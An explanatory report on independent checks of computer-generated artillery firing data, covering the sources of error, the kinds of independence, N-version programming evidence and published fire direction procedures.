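# Independent human checks of computer-generated artillery firing data

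## What firing data are and how computers came to produce them

Artillery usually fires at targets that its own crews cannot see. The gun may be many kilometers behind the people who can see the target, with hills or a town in between. The crew therefore relies on firing data, a set of numbers that somebody else has worked out. They specify the gun's direction and elevation, the amount of propellant and, for some shells, a fuze setting. If the data are wrong, the gun will still fire, but the shell will land in the wrong place.

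In the US Army, computers have produced firing data since the 1960s. Many armies also have people check the computer's answer by separate means before the gun fires. The computer's answer is the primary solution, and their figures are the check solution. The check is independent to the extent that it does not rely on the person, inputs, method or device used to produce the primary solution.

### One request for fire, from observer to gun

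*FM 6-30*, an older US Army manual for artillery observers, describes a team of three parts, which it calls the eyes, the brain and the brawn. The equipment in the manual is long out of date, but this three-part chain is still current.

The observer is close enough to see the target. If vehicles have stopped at a road junction, for example, the observer works out where the junction is and sends a request for fire, by radio or from a digital device, to the fire direction center (a command post in British usage). Fire direction involves two kinds of work. Tactical fire direction means deciding how to attack the target, for instance with which guns and what kind of shell. Technical fire direction means producing the firing data and turning them into commands for the guns. In the manual's scheme, the battalion's center does the tactical work, while each battery (the smaller unit that mans the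 guns) normally does its own technical work, with the battalion as backup.

The gun crew sets the gun, loads it and fires. The observer watches where the shells land and, if they miss, sends a correction. The fire direction center then computes new firing data, so a single mission can need several sets in quick succession, and any of them could contain a mistake.

Newer equipment shortens the chain from observer to gun. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, describe a 4th Infantry Division exercise in Colorado in which every forward observer carried a networked device. Software passed the observers' data to the division's artillery, and a fire support officer sent the mission on to the guns and followed it in real time. The description doesn't mention the fire direction center. In the 25th Infantry Division, which is trying out similar software, the center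 still runs the firing computations before anything goes to the guns, according to the US Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*. This difference matters when designing a check, because a person can compare numbers only where they are available long enough to read.

Some guns now receive their data by wire or radio link instead of by voice. The M777A2, a towed 155-millimeter howitzer, has an onboard computer and separate displays for the gunner and the section chief, and it exchanges data digitally with the fire direction center, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Tests M777A2 Howitzers With New Digital Fire Control*.

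### The settings themselves

Deflection is the horizontal angle to which the crew sets the gun, measured from a reference direction that the crew fixed when the gun went into position. Quadrant elevation is the vertical angle of the barrel above the horizontal. Gunners measure both in mils. NATO divides a full circle into 6,400 mils, so one mil spans about one meter at a distance of one kilometer. A deflection that is wrong by 10 mils therefore puts the shell about 100 meters to one side at a range of 10 kilometers, and about 200 meters at 20 kilometers.

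The charge is the amount of propellant behind the shell. It largely determines how fast the shell leaves the barrel and so how far it can go. The fuze setting is the time between firing and when a time fuze acts, which matters for shells that burst in the air or release something on the way down. A fuze that works on impact needs no time setting.

A set of firing data might be charge 4, deflection 3,180 mils, quadrant elevation 402 mils and fuze setting 21.5 (these figures are invented). The list is short enough that a trained person can compare two of them in seconds.

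More than one combination of charge and elevation can reach the same target. A larger charge needs a different elevation from a smaller one, and a gun can often reach the same spot on either a flat path or a steep, lobbed one. Two correct solutions may therefore differ greatly, so comparing them is useful only if both use the same charge, kind of shell and type of path.

### What goes in

The US Army's first widely issued gun computer was the M18, which soldiers knew as FADAC, for Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer. The Army's *Operation of the Gun Direction Computer M18, Cannon Gunnery Application* (1970) lists the computer's outputs as the charge, the deflection, the quadrant elevation, and the fuze setting or time of flight. The M18 calculated these by simulating the shell's flight, which required a good deal of information.

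The inputs include the positions and heights of the gun and the target, along with the conditions that push a shell off its ideal path. A weather message describes the air the shell will cross. Muzzle velocity, the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, varies between guns. The propellant's temperature affects how it burns, and the shell's weight affects how it flies. FACE, the British computer of the same era, used much the same inputs. *British Artillery Fire Control* reproduces its operator's panel, which had positions for the map coordinates of the battery and target, the weather, the charge temperature, the muzzle velocity and the projectile weight. The panel also had a position for latitude, which matters because the earth turns under the shell while it is in the air.

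According to the US Army manual for FADAC, the computer gives better data than manual work can if its inputs are accurate and correctly entered, but poor results if the inputs or procedures are wrong. The manual told supervisors to make sure that the operator had entered the right data and that none of it was obsolete, and it noted that they could call up every entry to check it. FADAC's warning lights covered such things as faulty internal transfers and numbers too large for the machine, but they would not have lit for a wrong number of a plausible size.

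*FM 6-30* put the average error in target location at about 500 meters for an observer with a map, a compass and binoculars. At 10 kilometers, if all of that error lay to one side, it would equal some 50 mils of deflection, far more than a computing error of a mil or two. The same manual says that laser range finders and position-locating devices do considerably better, and observers today carry better ones still, so the 500 meters should not be taken as a current figure. It does show that the largest errors can already be present in the data entered into the computer.

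### From chart to computer

Before computers, soldiers in the fire direction center plotted the guns and the target on a paper chart, measured direction and distance with a protractor, and looked up the matching elevation in printed firing tables, with corrections for the conditions of the day. By 1970 the Army's manual already described the FADAC computer as a cannon unit's primary means of solving its gunnery problem. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* calls the paper method slow and error-prone, but dates its end a generation too late, to the arrival of AFATDS, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, in the 1990s.

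FADAC weighed about 210 pounds without its table, read its programs from punched paper tape, showed its answers on glowing glass tubes and ran off a generator that needed its own operators. In *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025), Paige Lanier, an artillery officer in Vietnam, recalled that two soldiers could work out the data faster than the computer. That is one veteran's memory after more than half a century, but it fits with how the Army used the machine. The 1970 manual required units to keep a manual system beside the computer, normally in the same fire direction center, and to be ready to finish a mission by hand if the computer or its generator failed.

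The US Army Field Artillery School's *Computer Set Field Artillery General Cannon Gunnery Applications* (1981) introduced the next device, the TI-59, a commercial pocket calculator with gunnery programs on plug-in memory modules. At first it supplemented FADAC and the chart, and could provide the main solution when FADAC was unavailable, for instance on the move or with a single gun. The school planned to make the calculator the main part of an emergency kit once batteries received the new Battery Computer System, which would work alongside a larger system called TACFIRE, because the ability to fire without those computers "must be maintained."

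The calculator also shows that a "separate" method can still depend on the printed firing tables. Its programs used simple curves that the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had fitted to the tables, rather than simulating a trajectory, and for several kinds of shell the operator still had to consult the tables. Under standard conditions, its answers could differ from the tables by a few mils even when nobody had made an error, but a mistake in the tables would have been carried over into the calculator.

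Development of the next system, AFATDS, began in 1989, and the first units received it in 1995 (Demarest, 2023, *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software*). According to the US Army's *Give more, get more*, AFATDS also processes requests for fire automatically, offers several tactical solutions for a mission, monitors the mission as it runs, and makes and shares fire plans, for both the Army and the Marine Corps.

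Over these decades the manual method went from the standard way to produce firing data to a backup. Its use as a check grew out of that second role, since a team that can finish a mission on a chart when the computer fails can also use the chart to test the computer when it is working. Unlike a backup, which has to be ready for the rare day when the computer fails, a check has to be done on ordinary days while the guns are waiting, and it needs people who have kept up the skill. That need is part of the background to the US Army's return to manual training in 2019.

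### What the US and British armies use in late 2026

The US Army is replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite, or AXS, which is part of a wider command system called Next Generation Command and Control. On September 17, 2025, at a 4th Infantry Division live-fire event at Fort Carson, Colorado, Lanier fired what Rogers describes as the final AFATDS round of the exercise. AFATDS was still in use at the post months later, although the story presents that round as the end of an era. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window* shows a sergeant there entering firing data into AFATDS on February 3, 2026.

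Only two divisions, the 4th and the 25th, have been prototyping the new command system. In June 2026, the US Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced that the system was moving from prototyping to delivery. Breaking Defense reports that the Army plans to equip two divisions in 2027 and then three a year from 2028, until all eleven have it. In November 2026, Osborn's *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (2026) still described training, testing and development. Most of the Army's artillery therefore still has to use AFATDS, and will for some years. Mortar crews have moved faster, replacing their 20-year-old firing-data software with a phone application, as Terrill's *Army mortar crews trade laptops for phone app* (2026) reported in June.

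Soldiers seem glad of the change. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) describes the old system, AFATDS, as error-prone, and the 4th Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that troubleshooting was a normal part of running it. With AXS, he said, the gun was ready to fire before the crew had finished digging it in. Ellis was praising the new system's speed, and his account does not address whether it gives wrong data less often than AFATDS.

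At the start of the program, an official told DefenseScoop that AFATDS does the calculations and "that math has to stay" (*Army working on next gen fires platform*, 2023). There are good reasons to keep ballistic routines that have been used in firing for decades. But if AXS did inherit them, a unit that checks AXS against AFATDS is comparing two devices that share a method. Agreement between them would be some evidence that the operators typed the inputs correctly, but very little evidence that the routines are correct.

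The British Army's main system is the Fire Control Battlefield Information System Application (FC BISA). It generates firing data for artillery and mortars and runs on the army's Bowman communications system, according to DE&S, the defence ministry's equipment organization. The army also has a handheld device, the Fire Control Application, which its maker, CGI, says has been used on operations since October 2003. Both are due to stay in service for some time, and Defence Online's *FC BISA In Service Support Contract* gives 2035 as the planned out-of-service date. BAE Systems is developing a newer fire control system, but it is some way from being something British gunners could rely on. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems’ new digital fires system to be ready for demonstration* (2026) reports that the company hoped to show the software to customers by the end of the year.

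### Three things that "verification" can mean

People who say that someone should verify firing data may be asking for quite different work.

People checking firing data may want to know whether the computed settings are correct for the given positions, weather and ammunition. A second computation from the same inputs can check this, provided it uses a different method, so that it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

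People checking firing data may want to know whether the inputs are right. If an observer swaps two digits in the target's coordinates, the computer will correctly calculate settings for the wrong location. A soldier who plots the coordinates from the same message on a chart will get the same settings, so the two solutions will agree even though the shells will land in the wrong place. Catching the error takes a different source of information, such as a second look at the map or a question back to the observer.

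Or they may want to know whether anyone should fire on the target at all. *FM 6-30* makes the observer's team responsible for ensuring that both the target and the means of attack are lawful. It gives the example of a battalion of 155-millimeter howitzers firing at a sniper in a heavily populated town, which may break the law of war even if the firing data are accurate. The same question arises when an AI system recommends the target, and recomputing the deflection does not answer it.

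Independent checks of firing data test the calculation and, if carefully designed, the inputs. What follows is mainly about those two things. Other people choose the target, under separate procedures, and a fire direction center that has just seen two solutions match to the mil can easily forget that it has learned nothing about whether the target was the right one.

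## Which errors an independent check can catch

An error can enter a fire mission at any point from the observer's first look at the target until the shell bursts. A check compares two sets of firing data, so it reveals an error only when the error makes them differ. It misses errors that affect both sets in the same way and errors that enter after the comparison.

### Errors before the data leave the fire direction center

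The earliest error is a wrong target location. As with the observer's swapped digits, a second computation from the same message can't reveal it.

An operator can also mistype an input that the observer sent correctly. If the message gives the target's easting (its east-west map coordinate) as 4731, in units of ten meters, and the operator enters 4371, the computer will produce settings for a point 3.6 kilometers west of the target. A checker who enters the easting from the message will get very different firing data, but one who copies it from the first operator's screen will get the same data, and nobody will notice the mistake. Slips of this general kind are an old problem, and the U.S. Army's 1970 manual for the FADAC computer had a chapter on common mistakes and malpractices.

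A default value is harder to spot because nobody typed it. Some devices fill in a number when they start up or when the operator leaves a field blank. One deadly example comes from an air strike. According to TIME's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, a controller on the ground in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS device on December 5, 2001, while he was directing a B-52 bomber. The device restarted and, without his realizing it, began sending his own position as the aim point. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers. Recomputing the strike with that aim point would have given the same answer, but comparing the aim point with the known positions of friendly troops would probably have exposed the error.

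Other values stay in the computer between missions, such as the guns' positions, their muzzle velocities and small corrections for individual guns. In the US Army's 1st Battalion, 7th Field Artillery, someone entered 11.2 mils instead of 1.2 as one howitzer's azimuth offset, a correction to the gun's direction. The 10-mil error amounted to about 108 meters on the ground at a range of 11 kilometers.

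Whether a second computation reveals such an error depends on where the second computer gets its offset. If operators loaded both computers from one list, or copied the database from one to the other, both will contain 11.2. If the gun's own equipment applies the offset after the firing data arrive, the two solutions will agree because neither includes it. An easy way to look for such errors is to compare the offsets of all the guns, where 11.2 would stand out if the others were as small as 1.2. Firing can also expose the error, since one gun's shells would land about 100 meters from where they should, but it is better to find it beforehand. A wrong stored value affects every mission that uses it until somebody corrects it, whereas mistyping one target's coordinates normally spoils only one mission.

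A software fault is a mistake in the program that produces wrong firing data from correct inputs. A second computation can reveal the fault only if its method is different from the program's.

### Errors on the way to the gun and at the gun

Firing data can still be garbled on the way to the gun after two solutions have agreed. If the center sends a deflection of 3,180 mils by voice and the crew hears 3,118, the gun will point 62 mils off, or roughly 600 meters to one side at 10 kilometers. Recomputing doesn't help, because the center's figures are right. To catch the error, the crew has to read the numbers back, or the receiving device has to check the message for errors if it was sent digitally. A message can also be garbled earlier, between the observer and the center, and then both solutions start from the same garbled message.

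The crew may receive the right numbers but set the wrong ones, or load the wrong charge. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) describes the anniversary of an accident at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, on September 27, 1989, when an overcharged round from a distant training area struck a battery of trainees, killing three of them and a drill sergeant. Two computers that agree on charge 4 provide no evidence that the crew loaded it, so somebody has to look at the gun and the propellant.

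The size of a miss is not enough to identify its cause. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* reported that two shells landed about 1.5 miles short at Fort Drum, New York, in 2002 and killed two soldiers. Either a wrong elevation or a wrong charge could explain a miss of that distance.

Comparing numbers cannot reveal defective ammunition. On October 18, 2025, Marines at Camp Pendleton, California, fired artillery over Interstate 5 in a demonstration for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. They planned to fire 60 rounds, according to Insurance Journal, but a shell in the first volley burst early and the organizers canceled the rest. The shell burst 453 meters up and about one kilometer from the gun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'One in a million' malfunction rained shrapnel onto 5 Freeway* (2026). Fragments hit a highway patrol car and a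 motorcycle but injured nobody.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation* (2026) attributes the incident to a malfunction of the shell's electronic fuze, which should have set it off at a chosen point in its flight. KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion* (2026) reports that the investigator ruled out negligence by the Marines who handled and fired the ammunition. The investigators named the closeness of the guns to one another and stray electromagnetic energy as possible factors, but found "no definitive answer" as to why the fuze failed. The fuze's manufacturing standard allows one defect in a million, and Task & Purpose's *'One-in-a-million' malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode over highway, report finds* says that the model had malfunctioned only once before, at Fort Drum in 2017.

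An early burst can also result from a wrong fuze setting, which a second computation may well catch before the gun fires. A second computation could not have prevented the Camp Pendleton burst because, unlike in the 11.2 case, there was no wrong number to correct. The Marines had fired 30 rounds over the same freeway the day before, and some of the people investigators interviewed said that routine safety checks had been more frequent than usual. California had closed the freeway, which the Marine Corps had thought unnecessary, and the closure kept drivers from passing under the burst.

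### Four kinds of independence

Press accounts of Camp Pendleton disagree about the size of the box containing the six guns. The Los Angeles Times gives 50 by 50 meters, while Task & Purpose gives 165 by 165 yards, about nine times the area. Fifty meters is about 165 feet, so somebody probably wrote yards for feet. The mistake is visible from comparing the two articles but not from rereading the yards figure. But both articles rely on the same Marine Corps report, so comparing them would not reveal an error in the report's own figure.

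Something similar applies to firing data, and each of the four kinds of independence (person, inputs, method and device) exposes different errors.

The most common independent check uses a second person. This catches reading and typing errors only if that person works from the original message. A second operator who copies the first operator's inputs checks only the arithmetic, which is the part a working computer does best. Two soldiers who took the same course may also share a misunderstanding, such as which unit of measurement an input field expects.

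Independent inputs come from a different source, such as a second observer or a separate survey of the gun's position. They are the only protection against a number that was wrong before it reached the center, and they are often the hardest to get. In JBER's account of a US artillery exercise in Alaska, a soldier says of comparing results, "If they match up, we know the data we're sending is correct." According to the same account, a survey section supplied the positions and a weather section supplied the wind, temperature and pressure. If each section was the only source of its data, a match would not show whether the positions or the weather data were right.

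The second source can catch large errors even if it is less accurate than the first. The surveyors in Alaska locate a gun to within one meter, while GPS is accurate to about 10 meters. A GPS reading therefore can't reliably detect a survey error of 5 meters, but it would easily reveal one of 100 meters, and it takes very little time.

An independent method, such as the chart and printed tables, can expose software faults. It can also expose some default values, because a soldier working on paper has to find a value for each correction instead of letting the computer fill it in.

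If a second, independent device runs the same program as the first, it exposes only faults in the first device and differences between the data stored on the two. This check is still useful when different people loaded the two databases, but much less useful when one soldier copied the database from one device to the other.

The table shows what a second computation can catch when the checker reuses the inputs already entered, and what a stronger check requires. Reusing those inputs is the weakest form of the check.

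| Error | Does recomputing from the same entered inputs reveal it? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target location | No | Independent inputs, such as a second fix on the target |
| Mistyped input | No | A different person typing from the original message |
| Unnoticed default value | No | Independent inputs, or a paper method that has no defaults |
| Wrong stored data | No | A second device with separately loaded data, or a review of the stored values against their source |
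| Software fault | Only if the method differs | An independent method |
| Garbled transmission | No | A read-back, or an automatic test of the message |
| Wrong setting on the gun | No | A second person reading the setting at the gun |
| Wrong charge | No | A second person inspecting the propellant before loading |
| Defective ammunition | No | No comparison of firing data; only inspection and testing of the ammunition |

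Most of the answers in the middle column are "no." Recomputing is still useful, but on its own it guards against only a narrow class of errors. If the checker starts again from the original message, the check also guards against typing mistakes and takes perhaps a minute longer.

### Estimating the errors that remain

A simple formula shows how much the overlap between two solutions matters:

undetected error rate = p × [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

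The primary error rate, p, is the share of missions in which the primary solution is wrong. A share c of those errors is common to both solutions, and the comparison misses all of them. For the remaining share, 1 − c, the two solutions differ, and the checker detects the difference with probability d.

As an illustration with assumed values, if the primary solution is wrong in 0.1% of missions (p = 0.001), it will be wrong 100 times in 100,000 missions. If the independent solution shares 30% of those errors (c = 0.3), the two solutions will agree in 30 cases and the check will miss them. The other 70 errors will produce disagreements. If the checker notices 95% of these (d = 0.95), 3.5 will be missed on average. In total, 33.5 errors will get through, a rate of 0.000335, so the check removes about two-thirds of the errors.

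There are two ways to improve on this. The unit can make the checker more reliable, or it can reduce the overlap.

| c | d | Shared errors per 100,000 missions | Other errors missed | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 30 | 3.5 | 0.000335 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.000307 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 0.000300 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 15 | 4.25 | about 0.000193 |

Raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the number of disagreements the checker overlooks by four-fifths, but it cuts the total number of undetected errors by less than a tenth. Even a perfect checker leaves 30 errors undetected. Halving c removes over 40% of the undetected errors without changing the checker.

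This result depends on the starting figures. Halving the overlap, c, helps more than halving the checker's miss rate, 1 − d, whenever c is the larger of the two. With c at 0.3 and 1 − d at 0.05, reducing the overlap is clearly the better choice. If the two solutions had almost nothing in common but a tired checker missed 30% of the disagreements, improving the checker's attention would help more. Studies of human checkers are a better guide to d than a unit's confidence in its own people.

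The formula treats each mission as a separate chance of error, although a wrong stored value produces a run of wrong missions. It also ignores false alarms, in which the check solution is the wrong one and delays the mission unnecessarily. Finally, it covers only errors already in the firing data when the two solutions are compared. If p includes mistakes at the gun, c must include them too, because comparing two computations never reveals them, and c then becomes much larger.

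A unit will also struggle to measure c. At one error per 1,000 missions, it would need 100,000 missions to collect about 100 errors, and its check would not record the shared ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly found that at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A more practical approach is for a fire direction center to review every known error, including those from other units, and judge whether its own check would have repeated each one. This gives a rough estimate of c and shows what to change.

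### Separate work can produce the same mistakes

Setting c close to zero because two teams work separately assumes that their errors are independent. Software engineers had a reason to test this assumption, because N-version programming depends on it. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will hardly ever be wrong together.

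*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a version as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

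Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The researchers' statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level for any score above 2.33, and the score was 100.51.

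One program, version 8 from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of those and several hundred others. If their failures had been independent, the two would be expected to fail together less than once in a million cases. Someone using version 20 to check version 8 would have had a program by a different author at a different university, but no correct result to compare against in any of the 323 cases. Other pairs with the same organizational separation never failed together, so nobody could have used that separation to predict which pairs would.

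Without copying from each other, the programmers made the same mistakes about the same difficult points. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, better screens and automatic entry may reduce p for firing data while increasing c, because the errors that remain are the ones that people share.

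Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used, so it may not carry over to artillery. They also said that combining versions might still be worthwhile. Critics blamed the students' methods for the result, but *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that a later NASA study, with differently developed programs, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's own figures, a single version failed in 0.07% of cases on average and a group of three in 0.004%, so combining versions helped a great deal, though less than theory had predicted.

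Mark Joseph objected that two versions can fail on the same case and still give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that has to keep running has failed if most of its versions are wrong, whatever they produce. That is fair for a system that takes a vote, but Joseph's objection matters more for a fire direction center, which can stop. If its two solutions disagree, the crew can hold fire and investigate, even when both are wrong. The Swedish railways used paired programs in much this way, turning the signals red whenever the two gave different results. A check of this kind misses cases in which versions share the same wrong answer, and the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the number of those cases.

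Programs written by AI can also share errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools. They accepted 48 programs in three programming languages and found 429 joint failures in a million cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

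In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems to see which differences between programs matter most. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than a third when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions. This is a reason, when choosing a check on firing data, to care more about where the second method came from than about how different its screen looks.

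Two different artillery computers can use the same software for their ballistic calculations. The U.S. Army's *Development of firing tables for accuracy stretches back more than 100 years*, written around the end of 2018, describes the NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel, a software component that does these calculations inside larger systems. At that time, every operational cannon fire control system in the US Army and Marine Corps used it, as did systems in at least 20 countries. A fault in the kernel could therefore produce the same wrong answer on two American computers of different makes, or on the computers of two allied armies.

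Printed firing tables and the computer share some sources of error. The division at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, that works on the kernel also prepares the tables, and a companion program in the same software family generates tables. A soldier using a chart doesn't rely on the computer's defaults, its stored data or the software around the kernel, so the chart is still a useful check. But if the division has the wrong figures for how a particular shell flies, the chart and the computer can both be wrong, and it may take firing the shell to reveal the error.

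## Carrying out the check and settling disagreements

Checking firing data takes several people, who must work in the right order while an observer and a gun crew wait. The *Battery or Platoon Fire Direction Center SOP* (standing operating procedure) describes that order in detail. It is a public appendix to FM 6-40, the gunnery manual that the US Army and Marine Corps issued in April 1996, and the Army offered it as a guideline for units writing their own SOPs. It covers a fire direction center working by hand, although computers were already the primary means of producing firing data. A center that checks a computer's answer can follow the same order with a few changes.

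### From the observer's message to the last command

The radio operator writes down the request for fire and reads it back to the observer, loudly enough for everyone in the center to hear. Reading it back catches a number that got garbled on the radio, but an observer who had a number wrong from the start will confirm it.

The fire direction officer runs the center, and the section chief stands in when the officer is away. They plot the target on a map that shows friendly troops and the areas where fire is restricted. If the target is in the wrong place on that map, they can stop the mission before anyone works out the settings.

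Two soldiers, working separately, each plot the target on their own firing chart and measure the range and deflection. The senior fire direction specialist, whom the SOP calls the "computer," asks for the range, and the first chart operator announces it, for example 5,980 meters. The second operator compares this with his or her own measurement and calls "check" if the two are within 30 meters of each other, or "hold" if they aren't. They do the same for deflection, where the limit is 3 mils. After a "hold," the section chief inspects both charts and decides which figure to use.

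The specialist then turns the chart figures into settings for the gun. The officer and the section chief have to make sure the settings are correct, and they may follow the calculation using the printed tables, a slide rule based on them, or a small backup computer. Two people measure the chart data separately, but the check on the rest of the calculation depends on how closely two busy supervisors follow it. When a computer produces the primary solution, it makes more sense to compare two complete sets of firing data at the end of the calculation.

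Next, the officer and the section chief compare the result with the safety limits. The center computes these beforehand and writes them on a card called a safety T, which lists the minimum and maximum elevations, the deflection limits and the minimum fuze settings. If the data are within the limits, they announce "safe." If not, they announce "unsafe" and give the reason, such as a quadrant elevation 3 mils below the minimum. Because a mistake on the card would affect every mission the center checks against it, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (the same FM 6-40, with changes from October 1999) recommends that two safety-certified people compute the limits independently.

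By this time the specialist has already sent the guns their fuze setting and deflection, and is holding back only the quadrant elevation. The crew can save time by starting to turn the gun and prepare the shell, but it can't fire without the elevation. If a computer sends all the settings in one digital message, the center has to hold the whole message until the comparison is finished, or order the crew to wait for a separate command to fire.

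The specialist records the mission on a form called the record of fire. The SOP calls for keeping copies of these records and of the safety computations permanently, and it recommends a daily log of the time and content of every message. When the mission includes a check on a computer, the record should also contain both solutions, the difference between them, the names of the people who produced them, and the cause of any disagreement. If a unit records only the data it fired, it cannot later determine how much its two methods usually differ.

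All of these roles and figures are American. A British command post could make a similar comparison between FC BISA and the handheld Fire Control Application, but its own procedures should determine who compares the results and how large a difference is acceptable.

### Choosing the check solution

The person designing the check has to decide what to compare the computer's answer with. The table lists the main choices and the kinds of independence each gives.

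| Check solution | What it doesn't share with the primary solution | What it catches best |
|---|---|---|
| Paper chart and printed tables | Method and device, plus the person and the typed inputs if a second soldier plots from the original message | Software faults, unnoticed default values, typing errors |
| Second computer | Device, plus the person and the typed inputs if a second soldier enters them | Typing errors, including small ones |
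| Handheld calculator | Device, and part of the method if its program is different | Typing errors, some software faults |
| Another fire direction center | Person, device and typed inputs, plus stored data if that center loads its own | Typing errors, wrong stored values |
| Precomputed safety limits | The time of preparation, and the people if others prepared them | Data that would put a shell outside the permitted area |
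| Rough look at a map | Person and method | Large errors, including some wrong target locations |

The chart is the most independent check a center can do with its own people. Of the other methods on the list, only the safety limits and the look at the map are less precise.

According to the U.S. Army's *Fire Support Command and Control* (2018), the primary function of CENTAUR, a lightweight computer system, was to provide a second calculation to check AFATDS or manual work. The *FSC Brochure* adds that CENTAUR could take over if AFATDS was unavailable. If CENTAUR used the same NATO ballistic software as the Army's other cannon systems, a fault in that software would have affected both answers. But two computers that share a method should agree almost exactly when given the same inputs, so a unit can investigate a difference of a single mil. A difference that small between a computer and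 a chart would mean nothing.

A handheld calculator falls between the two. The TI-59, for instance, was independent of the large computer's software but not of the printed tables. A newer handheld device may run the same ballistic routines as the main system, so a unit has to find out whether its device does before counting it as a separate method.

Another fire direction center can also do the second computation. Under the older observer's manual, FM 6-30, the battalion's center listens to all the radio nets that carry requests for fire, so it can take the target from the observer's own words instead of from the battery's screen. But if the battalion and the battery get their weather data and gun positions from the same source, any errors in that information will affect both computations.

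Safety limits are quick to use and can be computed before any mission starts, but they don't test whether the data are accurate. An example in the U.S. Army's *Mortar Training Strategy* (2008) has lateral limits 720 mils apart. For a target in the middle, 4 kilometers from the mortar, an error in direction could put a shell about 1.4 kilometers off target and still within the limits. The same manual advises evaluators at live-fire exercises to let a mission with an error go ahead if the shells will still land within the safety limits, so that the team can find and correct its own mistake. That is reasonable for training on an empty range, but if friendly troops or civilians are near the target, a shell that lands within the limits can still kill them.

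The limits also leave no spare room for mistakes. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) sets the edges of the impact area by the normal scatter of shells, measured in probable errors. One probable error is the distance from the average point of impact within which half the shells fall. The impact area extends eight probable errors beyond the sides and far edge of the target area, and twelve beyond the near edge, toward the guns. The regulation states that these distances do not compensate for errors or nonstandard conditions.

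A rough look at a map can catch large errors without any calculation. Someone who knows where the guns, the observer and the friendly troops are checks whether the answer makes sense. For example, if an observer who can see 3 kilometers reports a target that plots 9 kilometers away from him, the location is probably wrong. An error of 5 mils would be too small to see on the map.

These choices work better together than alone. In a computer-based center, it is sensible to have a second soldier work out a chart solution using the target from the original message, and to apply the safety limits and the map check on every mission. If the unit can't staff the chart all day, a second computer with separately typed inputs is a decent substitute for routine missions. A second computer doesn't check the method, so the unit should still compare the computer with the chart at intervals, and whenever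 it receives new software or a new kind of shell.

### What public rules require

*Range Safety*, which took effect on June 23, 2025, is the newest of the public US rules and the least specific about the computation. It requires commanders of artillery battalions and larger units to run a safety training program with annual certification. The people they certify must include the fire direction officer and the chief fire direction computer (another name for the section chief). It doesn't require a separate safety officer for the battery, although a commander may appoint one. Its rules on certification and on firing cannons don't require a second computation of each mission. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps leave the duties of certified people to field manuals and training circulars.

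Those manuals are more specific but older. The 1996 SOP's guidelines include a chart-to-chart check and a safety check on every mission. The SOP also ranks the methods, with the battery's computer first, a smaller computer as backup, and manual work ready to take over at any time. It says each center should keep one chart for emergencies. A chart-to-chart check requires two charts, so a unit that followed this advice needed some other check, which the SOP doesn't describe.

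It is unclear how much of FM 6-40 is still in force. The Marine Corps lists *MCRP 3-10E.4*, dated December 11, 2014, as current. Its description repeats the opening of FM 6-40's preface almost word for word, so it is probably the same manual under a new number. An Army unit should find the edition that now applies to it before copying a tolerance from the 1996 manual.

Local rules can add requirements. The range regulation of Fort Bliss (2020), a large Army post in Texas, requires units to have a manual firing chart available even if they use computers, but it doesn't require them to use the chart on every mission. Weather data in the fire control system must be no more than four hours old. Observers must draw the firing unit's safety box on their own maps and engage only targets inside it, which adds a second map check.

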